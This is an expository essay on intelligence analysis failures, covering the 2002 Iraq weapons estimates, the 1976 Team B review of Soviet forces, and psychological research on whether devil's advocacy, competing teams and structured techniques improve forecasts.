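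The evidence on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was no better. Analysts thought activity at Iraqi chemical sites had increased, but the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* explains that more frequent surveillance flights had produced more photographs of the same activity. The claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, which must have made the claim look better supported than it was.

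The analysts had missed Iraq's weapons programme in 1990 and were afraid of missing another. That was a good reason to take the possibility seriously. The commissioners accepted the analysts' suspicion of Iraq but blamed them for letting it grow so strong that they wanted proof that Iraq had no such weapons.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could again visit the suspect sites. About two weeks before the war, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If the inspectors had even a 60 percent chance of detecting one, their failure to find it should by itself have lowered a 30 percent suspicion to about 15 percent. By then the US government had publicly committed itself to the view that Iraq had revived its programme.

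### Who checked the tubes

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the failure and reported in July 2004. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. It also found that the CIA's first reports on its tests of the tubes were misleading and in places incorrect.

Outsiders reviewed the tubes, but the CIA controlled most of the review. According to an account from the CIA's side, quoted in National Review, the agency brought in a "red team" from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges, and they concluded that the tubes were better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The Senate committee, however, thought that the outside contractors the CIA consulted had known too little to disagree.

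The senators also criticised the CIA for shutting out people who disagreed. Its analysts had not asked the Energy Department to help test whether the tubes were strong enough to spin in a centrifuge. One analyst told the committee that they had been trying to prove "some things that we wanted to prove". According to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004), the Senate investigators thought CIA managers should have played devil's advocate and made their analysts listen to the dissenters.

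The government already had a body for settling such disputes, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of experts from several agencies. It discussed the tubes once, in early August 2002. Officials postponed a second meeting, and a third, planned for September, never took place. The agencies then had only weeks to finish the estimate. Albright writes that each agency had one vote on the tubes, so those that knew nothing about centrifuges easily outvoted those that understood them.

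More centrifuge experts might not have been enough. They could judge whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, but the stronger evidence was about rockets. The CIA relied for rocket expertise on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The center's two main rocket specialists did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

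The Energy Department's dissent was also weaker than it looked, because its representatives rejected the theory about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They based this partly on reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, which were later traced to forged documents. One of the department's analysts later admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly, on both points.

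After the Senate report, the CIA's acting director said every National Intelligence Estimate now went through a devil's-advocate analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

### Telling true alarms from false ones

A history of deception is not enough to tell a true alarm from a false one. The Soviet Union lied about its biological weapons, and Iraq hid its nuclear programme from inspectors in 1991. By 2002 Iraq had a long record of lying about weapons, but it had almost nothing to hide. Such a record is a reason to start with a higher probability that a programme exists and to expect that a search could miss it, but finding nothing is still not evidence that the programme exists.

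The true alarms eventually rested on evidence that was hard to explain innocently. In 1991 inspectors found parts of uranium enrichment equipment that Iraq had not declared. In Sverdlovsk, most of the anthrax victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on a single day. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern, which outside scientists could not establish until the 1990s. By contrast, the aluminium tubes and the site near Semipalatinsk had ordinary explanations that fitted at least as well as the alarming ones.

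It also mattered whether anyone could check what a source said. Pasechnik and Curveball were both defectors who described secret biological work. British officials questioned Pasechnik themselves, British and American inspectors visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, and another senior official defected the next year and confirmed much of his account. Curveball was handled by a foreign intelligence service that would not let the Americans question him directly, and no reliable source confirmed his account.

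These tests are easier to apply in hindsight. An agency that had insisted on strong evidence would have avoided the error of 2002, but it would still have missed Iraq's programme in 1990 and the size of the Soviet biological programme until Pasechnik defected. In such cases, analysts can do no better than say how likely they would be to detect a programme if one existed. In November 1990, an honest analyst would have said "not very likely", and readers would have known not to take much comfort from the estimate.

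Site inspections tend to expose false alarms about hidden programmes, but a programme that nobody discovered can't appear on any list of mistakes. The agencies may therefore have missed more programmes than the record shows.

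## Team B in 1976: its claims and what followed

In 1976, outsiders read the secret evidence behind the intelligence agencies' annual forecast of Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States, and wrote their own assessments. Team B's warnings about missile accuracy, submarine detection and beam weapons all came from this exercise. Of the three outside panels, the one on Soviet strategic objectives attracted nearly all the attention, and writers often call it Team B.

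### Colby refuses and Bush agrees

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work for the White House. Its members included Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and George Shultz, a former Treasury secretary. They believed the agencies had been underestimating the progress of Soviet weapons, much as Wohlstetter had argued in public. In August 1975 their chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" in a letter to President Ford.

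William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the other intelligence chiefs. He told Ford it was hard to see how an ad hoc group could prepare a more thorough assessment than the agencies. He suggested that the board first read the estimate the agencies were then writing. The board read it and found weaknesses. Colby's *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975) defended that year's estimate and the previous one. He sent a copy to the White House in case the president got "a very erroneous impression" of the estimates.

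In January 1976 George H. W. Bush replaced Colby. The board asked again in April, Bush agreed, and by June they had settled the ground rules. In *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, Cahn attributes the change to the election, arguing that the exercise was a way to placate the right of Ford's party, from which he faced a strong challenge. Cahn had worked on arms control for President Carter and was critical of the project, but the timing fits this explanation. Bush also had less to lose than Colby, since he had played no part in the estimates under attack.

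### The panels and their evidence

One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, another Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third. Its other members were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation; Daniel Graham, a retired Army general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; and John Vogt, a retired Air Force general. The panel had five advisers, among them Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, who then worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

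Team B openly acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The organisers asked the panel whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. That is easier than working out the most probable aims, because people can make a good case for many false claims.

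Team B's members could read the classified data behind the official estimate, and several experts briefed them, including the retired Sherman Kent. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little. The Navy also tightly controlled much of what it knew about Soviet anti-submarine warfare, which made some evidence hard to get.

The agencies wrote their own 1976 estimate at the same time, and the two sides met formally three times to argue over the drafts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated the exercise in 1978, criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate such prominent opponents.

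Pipes's panel spent much of its report criticising what the agencies had written since 1962. Instead of writing a full rival estimate, it scattered its own forecasts through ten short papers on particular subjects. In many of these forecasts, the panel said only that something "could" or "may" happen. Its clearest forecast was of the number of Backfire bombers.

### The Backfire bomber

In 1976 the Backfire was a new Soviet bomber that could attack targets in Europe and China and ships at sea. American analysts disagreed over whether it was also meant to attack the United States. The answer mattered for arms control because a bomber that could reach the United States might count towards a treaty's limits.

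The panel thought the Soviet Union would probably build the Backfire in large numbers, "with perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984, so the overestimate ratio is 2.1. The panel knew of just over 20 aircraft at two bases. To reach 500, the factory would have had to build more than 60 a year, but it built about 30 a year on average. The panel had seen photographs of the factory being enlarged and thought production might exceed its forecast.

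Arms control explains little of the gap. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised in 1979 not to increase production, the rate was already about 30 a year.

The Backfire's range was also in dispute. A bomber's radius is how far it can fly and still return home. Most of the agencies credited the Backfire with a radius of about 2,800 nautical miles without refuelling. A new CIA analysis of twelve flights put it at 1,850 to 2,100. The panel answered that the difference was ceasing to matter, because every Backfire seen so far had a probe for refuelling in the air. With two refuellings, the radius would be more than 3,000 nautical miles even on the CIA's estimate. The panel added that the United States planned to send its own FB-111 bombers to the Soviet Union with several refuellings, although their unrefuelled radius was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

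The panel acknowledged the evidence against its own view. The Soviet Union had few tankers, and Backfire crews had practised refuelling very little, flown fairly short missions and not used the Arctic bases they would need to attack North America. But the panel thought a new tanker might soon appear. It also doubted that the Soviet Union would want hundreds of Backfires for Europe and China when it was building a smaller bomber, the Fencer, that could hit many of the same targets.

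Garthoff writes that the panel considerably overestimated the Backfire's range and that the aircraft was obviously designed for targets around the Soviet Union. The Soviet military later trained its crews and based its squadrons for that purpose, as the CIA had consistently argued.

The panel was right that the Backfire could fly farther if tankers refueled it, but it mistakenly treated American plans for the FB-111 as a guide to Soviet plans for the Backfire. This was mirror-imaging, which the panel itself called perhaps the gravest fault in the official estimates. Analysts had made a very similar mistake about Soviet tankers in the 1950s.

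### Mobile missiles

The panel also worried about two missiles that the Soviet Union could move on vehicles and hide. The SS-16 was a three-stage ICBM, and the shorter-range SS-20 used its first two stages. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to put the SS-16 into about 60 existing silos, and probably to give up the mobile version if it signed a new arms control treaty. The panel instead believed that the programme would "continue apace" and that Soviet engineers would give the missile several warheads and better accuracy.

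According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never deployed the SS-16. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, it agreed not to produce, test or deploy the missile or build its third stage. Because the treaty affected the outcome, the case does not clearly show what the Soviet Union would have done without one. But the agencies had forecast that a treaty would probably stop the mobile version, while the panel thought arms control would constrain the Soviet Union only where it did not interfere with Soviet goals.

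The panel's larger fear was that the Soviet Union could secretly store third stages and add them to its SS-20s in a crisis. This would quickly have given missiles aimed at Europe and China the range to reach the United States. The agencies agreed that this was feasible, and the panel fairly complained that they had not discussed it in their estimates. The panel also correctly expected the Soviet Union to build many SS-20s. The Soviets eventually deployed more than 400 launchers but never converted any of the missiles into ICBMs.

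The panel had forecast only that the Soviet Union would keep the option of converting SS-20s into ICBMs, so the outcome does not refute that forecast. Readers were still likely to take the warning as a reason to count SS-20s as possible ICBMs, which would have added hundreds of missiles to the estimated threat.

### Missile and air defence

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union only a small defence against ballistic missiles. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had lost confidence in such defences. The panel replied that Soviet research had continued at a high level, and that mobile radars and interceptors, combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce a significant ABM capability".

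Garthoff counts this as a forecast that the Soviet Union would field a mobile missile defence, which it did not. The panel's wording was more cautious, and in the declassified text its members neither called deployment likely nor gave a date. They did reject the agencies' view that the existing anti-aircraft missiles were unsuitable for missile defence, but the agencies were right about the SA-5, the main missile in dispute.

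The separate air-defence panel studied how well the Soviet Union could stop bombers that flew low to avoid radar. It caused much less public argument than Pipes's panel. Cahn reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later examined data from 1972 to 1991 and found that officials had overestimated both the number of Soviet air defences and their effectiveness against existing American bombers. The auditors were judging the government's threat assessments, so their finding does not directly measure the panel's accuracy. But it means that anyone who pressed for a higher estimate of these defences in 1976 was pushing the agencies further from the truth.

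### Civil defence

The Soviet Union had a large programme to shelter people and evacuate cities in a nuclear war. It had been under the Ministry of Defence since 1971, and the panel estimated that it cost the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year. The panel said Soviet planners aimed to keep casualties below 10 million. It saw "no reason to believe" that the Soviets would fail to hold casualties to an acceptable level and preserve their political system if they continued their efforts.

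The panel correctly found that the agencies had paid too little attention to Soviet civil defence. From 1966 until 1974 the agencies left it out of the summaries of their estimates of Soviet defences, which were usually the only part that senior officials read. When they did include it, they gave it one sentence, concluding that it could not prevent massive casualties or the breakdown of the economy. The panel objected that it knew of no serious study to support this. In the 1976 estimate the agencies conceded that the programme was "more extensive and better developed" than they had understood.

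CIA analysts then did the missing work. By March 1980 they had calculated the immediate effects of an American attack under different levels of preparation:

| Soviet preparation | Casualties | Of whom killed |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 120 million | 85 million |
| City shelters fully occupied | 100 million | 60 million |
| Shelters occupied and cities evacuated | 40 million | 15 million |

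Even in the best case, casualties would be at least four times the Soviet goal, and the analysts expected the totals to rise during the 1980s. Evacuation would reduce casualties the most, but the agencies had long pointed out that Soviet plans needed several days' warning. Evacuating Soviet cities would also have alerted the United States, which could have moved more of its bombers and submarines out of danger.

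These figures come from a model, so they can't refute the panel the way a count of bombers can. But they do support the one-sentence judgment that the panel had criticised. The agencies' conclusion was defensible, though they had shown no analysis to justify it.

US Air Force intelligence went further than the panel, claiming in 1976 that Soviet civil defence had already put the United States at a "serious strategic disadvantage". The State Department called the programme a "prudent hedge" that would not make Soviet leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war. The agencies gave the subject one paragraph in the 1980 estimate, and nobody dissented.

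### Military spending

The panel's case on spending started from an error the agencies had made. Until 1975, they estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 6 to 8 percent of its national output on its military, no more than the American share. A source who had studied the Soviet military budget for 1970 then reported a total twice the US estimate for that year. The agencies accepted that their estimates had been too low by about the same factor for 10 to 12 years.

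The panel took this as evidence that the Soviet military had priority over civilian needs. It wrote that Soviet strategic forces had "yet to reflect any constraining effect of civil economy competition" and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future.

The same evidence could also be read as a reason to expect the Soviet build-up to slow. CIA analysts estimated Soviet spending largely by counting weapons and working out what each would cost, so the correction meant mainly that the weapons were more expensive than they had thought, not that there were twice as many. It showed that Soviet leaders were willing to pay a great deal for their forces, but also that each additional weapon took more from the rest of the economy.

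The growth of Soviet military spending slowed around 1976. From 1976 to 1983 US officials put it at 4 to 5 percent a year, but in 1982 CIA analysts found that it had averaged only about 2 percent since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Over seven years, spending rises by 36 percent at a growth rate of 4.5 percent a year, but by only 15 percent at 2 percent. Garthoff adds that Soviet leaders had cut the rate of growth at about the time the panel was describing a relentless build-up, and did not raise it again for nine years.

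The agencies had made this error as well. The finding does not rule out the panel's view of the cause, which allowed that technical problems or production limits might hold Soviet forces back. Slower growth alone does not show whether Soviet leaders were worried about the civilian economy or their factories were struggling.

Officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations had cited the faster growth as a reason to spend more on American forces. The CIA disclosed the lower figure in testimony to Congress in 1983. In response, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other Reagan officials stopped mentioning the subject.

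### Superiority within ten years

The panel's most alarming conclusion, which it printed in italics, was that within ten years Soviet leaders "may well expect to achieve a degree of military superiority" that would let them pursue their aims far more aggressively and perhaps directly challenge vital Western interests. The panel also said that a threat could come earlier, peaking in about 1980 to 1983.

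This is a claim about what Soviet leaders expected, and the panel had expressly declined to judge whether they would succeed, so it is harder to refute than a forecast of Soviet superiority. Still, later evidence about Soviet thinking counts against it. In 1981, in the middle of the supposed period of danger, Soviet intelligence began an unusually large alert to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. The alert lasted for much of the decade. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and proposing radical disarmament.

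The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A defender of the panel could cite the invasion as the greater boldness the panel had expected, but it was not a direct challenge to the West. A few months later, CIA analysts judged that the nuclear balance might give Soviet leaders somewhat more freedom to act, but only in places that mattered less to the United States, such as Afghanistan.

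The Soviet Union did not gain superiority in warheads either. In 1980 it had 65 percent as many intercontinental warheads as the United States, which had 9,200. It came closest to equality in 1990, when it had 84 percent as many.

The panel said the Soviet effort had no peacetime parallel in the twentieth century except Nazi Germany's rearmament in the 1930s. Garthoff points to a closer parallel in the United States. The Soviet Union added 1,050 intercontinental missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then stopped adding missiles and instead put more warheads on each one.

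### What Soviet leaders believed about nuclear war

The panel devoted most of its argument to Soviet doctrine, which cannot be counted the way weapons can. American policy assumed that neither side could win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. The panel held that Soviet leaders had rejected this idea, known as mutual assured destruction, and had decided in the 1960s that "nuclear war could be fought and won".

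A good deal of evidence supported part of this. Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel also reported that US intelligence had identified more than 700 command posts and similar facilities strengthened against nuclear attack. This observation held up well, and later official estimates described extensive efforts to protect the Soviet leadership. But a government that expected to be attacked would also build such bunkers, so they did not show that the Soviet Union planned to attack.

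Military officers are also supposed to plan for victory if deterrence fails, so their writings don't settle what their political leaders believed. Andrian Danilevich, a retired general of the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers after the Cold War that a 1972 briefing on the effects of a nuclear war had terrified Brezhnev. In an exercise that followed, Brezhnev had to press a button to launch unarmed missiles, and he repeatedly asked for assurance that it was safe. This is one man's recollection, but it doesn't suggest that Brezhnev expected to win a nuclear war.

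In 1976 the US agencies disagreed about how Soviet leaders viewed nuclear war. The CIA's analysts thought Soviet leaders were trying to ensure they would come out of a war better than the United States. The military services thought Soviet leaders considered it possible to survive with enough strength to dominate the postwar world. The State Department thought Soviet leaders did not regard winning or surviving such a war as a practical aim. Garthoff, who favours something close to the State Department's view, concedes that the debate cannot be completely resolved even now. But the panel also stated that there was no evidence of Soviet leaders accepting any part of mutual assured destruction, and he calls that statement demonstrably untrue.

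The panel also interpreted Soviet words and actions in a way that made its theory very hard to disprove. It treated what Soviet leaders told their own people as sincere, and assumed that any milder statements to Westerners were meant to influence foreign opinion. It attributed the leaders' caution in past crises to military weakness, and predicted that they would become bolder as they grew stronger. The panel could therefore count aggressive behaviour as support for its theory without counting peaceful behaviour against it. CIA analysts reasoned in a similar way about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

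Some of the historical evidence was weak too. The panel cited Alexander Suvorov, an eighteenth-century Russian field marshal, and translated his ideal as the "science of conquest". Cahn points out that the phrase means the science of winning, which generals in every country study.

### Judging the exercise

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. This is close to true of the forecasts that can be checked, but too harsh on the report as a whole. The panel was right that the agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, partly because of mirror-imaging, and that they had neglected civil defence. Garthoff himself documents the underestimates of the 1960s at length. He was also not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the SALT negotiations,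 which the panel regarded as a Soviet device for gaining an advantage.

In 1976 the panel wrongly assumed that the agencies' forecasts were still too low, as they had been in the 1960s, and tried to correct them. Since 1974, the agencies had instead been overestimating how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces.

In his 1986 article *Team B*, Pipes defended the exercise against what he considered a myth. In a 2003 interview, he said that the panel had dealt only with Soviet nuclear strategy and had been proved right that it differed from American strategy. That is a reasonable defence of the panel's main argument, although the evidence is less conclusive than he suggested. It does not cover the papers on bombers, missiles and spending, in which the panel made claims well beyond strategy.

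The Senate committee did not judge whose estimates were right. It thought outside review was legitimate, and that Pipes's panel had made some valid technical criticisms and some useful suggestions about how to write estimates. It also agreed that the agencies' discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. But it found that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome. It also faulted the panel for spending so much effort on old estimates, when the organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The committee recommended continuing outside reviews, with members who represented a broader range of opinion.

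Three senators added their own views to the Senate committee's report. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B's one-sided membership on the grounds that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been too low. He argued that it would have made equal sense in 1962 to appoint a panel of people who had doubted the missile gap.

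Moynihan also proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. In 1978 he thought that the agencies had failed this test and that the panel's approach might predict better. The panel's approach did not do better on the number of Backfires, the SS-16 or the pace of Soviet spending.

In March 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, reprinted extracts from the panel's report as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. The introduction praises the panel for identifying mirror-imaging and other faults that, in the editors' view, still harm US assessments of adversaries. The editors left out the passage explaining that the organisers had chosen members for their sombre views. They also left out all ten papers on particular subjects, so the reprint includes the argument about doctrine but not the forecast of 500 Backfires.

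### The effect on later estimates

The editors of the 2025 reprint also write that the panel changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. A similar claim appeared as early as December 1976, when the New York Times reported that the panel had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee found that this was incorrect.

Garthoff thinks the panel had little direct effect. The CIA's statements about Soviet objectives became more cautious and equivocal, and the panel encouraged Air Force intelligence and others who already agreed with it. Where later estimates of particular weapons moved toward the panel's views, he attributes the change to new evidence. In the March 1980 estimate, the CIA again described the nuclear balance as approximate parity, while the military services still dissented.

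The panel had more influence outside the agencies. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press, and the Senate committee could not establish who. Pipes, Nitze and Van Cleave helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against détente and for higher military spending. In 1978 Moynihan wrote that the panel's view of Soviet ambitions had gone in a year "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

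In 1981 Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff and began an inquiry into what the CIA had done with the panel's report. The administration did not pursue the inquiry. By then it had no objection to the official estimates, in which even the lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high.

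## Does adversarial review make forecasts more accurate?

Team B's forecasts of Soviet weapons were mostly too high, but that does not show that outside review is a bad idea. The organisers had picked people who already thought the official estimates were too low, and a different panel using the same method might have done better. Psychologists have since tested several kinds of organised disagreement on many groups, which gives better evidence about the method than a single case.

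### How the methods are meant to work

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred conclusion. After the analysts write a draft, the advocate looks for the assumptions it most depends on and makes the strongest case that they are wrong. The analysts must then answer that case or change the draft. This method needs only one extra person, but everyone knows that the advocate is playing a role. The analysts can answer the weaker points, ignore the rest and become more confident in their conclusion.

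Competing teams write separate estimates from the same evidence. If they disagree, they can trace the difference to a particular assumption and look for a fact that would settle it. Much of the benefit therefore comes after both drafts are finished. In 1976 the two sides met, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found little give-and-take between them on the broader issues of Soviet objectives. If nobody makes the teams confront each other's drafts, the reader gets two estimates and can choose the more welcome one.

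Red-team role-play is mainly a remedy for mirror-imaging. The organisers give players an adversary's aims, resources and information and ask them to decide what to do. Analysts compare those decisions with the official estimate's assumptions. But the players know only as much about the adversary as their own side does, so an American officer playing a Soviet planner may still plan like an American. One game also produces only one possible decision and doesn't show how likely it is.

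All three methods depend on who takes part. The president's advisory board asked for the 1976 review and also helped choose the panels. Suppose there is an even chance that an estimate is too low. A one-sided panel might call it too low 95 percent of the time when it is, and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. A verdict of "too low" from that panel should raise the probability from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. If a more balanced panel would give that verdict 70 percent of the time when the estimate is too low and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, its verdict should raise the probability to 70 percent. The one-sided panel may still produce good arguments, but readers have to check them one by one because its verdict is weak evidence.

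Organisers also need to score the reviewers' forecasts later to learn which reviewers to use again. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that scoring intelligence estimates is more feasible and more desirable than most people assume.

### The accuracy of ordinary forecasts

How much a review can improve forecasts depends partly on how accurate they already are. The best measurements of the accuracy of ordinary intelligence forecasts come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports.

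The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases and explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts' forecasts explained about 20 percent.

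The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example changing 75 percent to 90 percent. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

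They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, as well as the 16 percent or so of all forecasts in which analysts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. Treating each forecast without a number as a 50 percent forecast raises the Brier score only to 0.097. But worst-case forecasts are usually worded with "could" and "might", so the forecasts that are easiest to score may not be typical of warnings.

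Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that many of the questions had been easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, then examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. They translated the words used in the forecasts, such as "likely", into numbers. The analysts again did very well and were again underconfident. The key judgments, which the reports highlighted for readers, were as accurate as the rest, and Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

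Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that 96 percent of the forecasts in the first study looked less than a year ahead. The forecasts of Soviet missiles that went badly wrong looked much further ahead. The Brier score also treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad, and it doesn't account for how serious an error is, even if the error is about a world war. The Canadian results are therefore a good baseline for short-range political forecasts, but they are little help in judging how well anyone can predict an adversary's arsenal ten years ahead.

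A manager checked each Canadian forecast, and the analysts normally consulted other experts and officials, so these forecasts are also not a baseline for unreviewed ones. A special adversarial review would have to improve on those checks.

American evidence is less clear. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff traded on their forecasts. The reports rarely gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The market was more accurate than those estimates. But *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the comparison, points out that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. Their estimates for the reports also closely followed their own opinions, so the estimates may be a poor measure of what the reports meant.

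### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes an experiment where people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups a fourth person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

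People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. Sincere dissent was better at getting people to consider other views. The experimenters had participants list their thoughts, which showed how they reasoned but not whether they reached the right answer.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference between real disagreement and devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed from the start, and told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it affected how confident the members were.

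Testing whether disagreement leads to better decisions is harder, because a group with more opinions is also more likely to include someone who is right. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) solved this problem by controlling what each person knew. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, and those facts made a weaker candidate look best. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

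Groups that agreed at the start hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed found it significantly more often, even when all three members had started with a wrong choice, and more often still when one member had favoured it from the beginning. Disagreement helped mainly because these groups discussed the candidates more intensively.

Earlier results were less consistent. In 1985 Stasser and Titus found that 83 percent of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were divided among them. Disagreement did not help in that experiment. Groups with two opposing factions chose the best option 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that agreed. The later experiment is better evidence because disagreement could be varied without also changing whether anyone favoured the right answer.

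In intelligence agencies, too, some people often have relevant facts that others lack, as happened with the dimensions of Iraq's rockets in the dispute about the aluminium tubes.

Devil's advocacy still seems better than no challenge at all. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in earlier research, groups using it performed better than groups that relied on expert advice without organised conflict. Groups using dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions, also performed better. But Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team caution that these techniques also give discussion more structure, which might account for some of the improvement.

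An agency that wants a useful critic should therefore look for someone who really disagrees with it. The organisers of Team B did this for the panel on Soviet objectives, but they chose members who largely agreed with one another, so the panel had little of the internal disagreement that helped the groups in the 2006 experiment.

### Structured analytic techniques

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress required US agencies to use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their biases. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which requires analysts to criticise the explanation they favour.

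The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Oddly, this means that an explanation with four pieces of evidence strongly for it and one strongly against it, which scores −2, ranks below one with almost no evidence either way and a single mild objection, which scores −1.

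Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH and let the others work as they liked. All the analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, so the experimenters could calculate the correct answers with Bayes' rule.

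| | With ACH | Without ACH | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.59 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which evidence was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. With so few people, that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average.

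The comparison probably understates any effect of ACH, good or bad, because about 80 percent of the analysts in the other group drew up a similar table on their own, and most of those using ACH didn't follow its rule of counting only the evidence against an explanation. The puzzle also had exact statistics and no deception, unlike most intelligence work. But the result is evidence against the official claim that ACH is "highly effective", for which the US government's handbook cites no evidence.

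Earlier tests gave mixed results. Artner, Girven and Bruce's RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describes two experiments published in 2000 in which military analysts tested hypotheses in a structured way. Their accuracy improved markedly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence, but only among people who were not intelligence professionals. The RAND study also reports that devil's advocacy has sometimes made people more confident in the explanation they already preferred.

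The agencies adopted the techniques without waiting for such evidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) quotes Heuer asking in 2010 whether ACH needed empirical testing. He thought common sense was enough to show its value.

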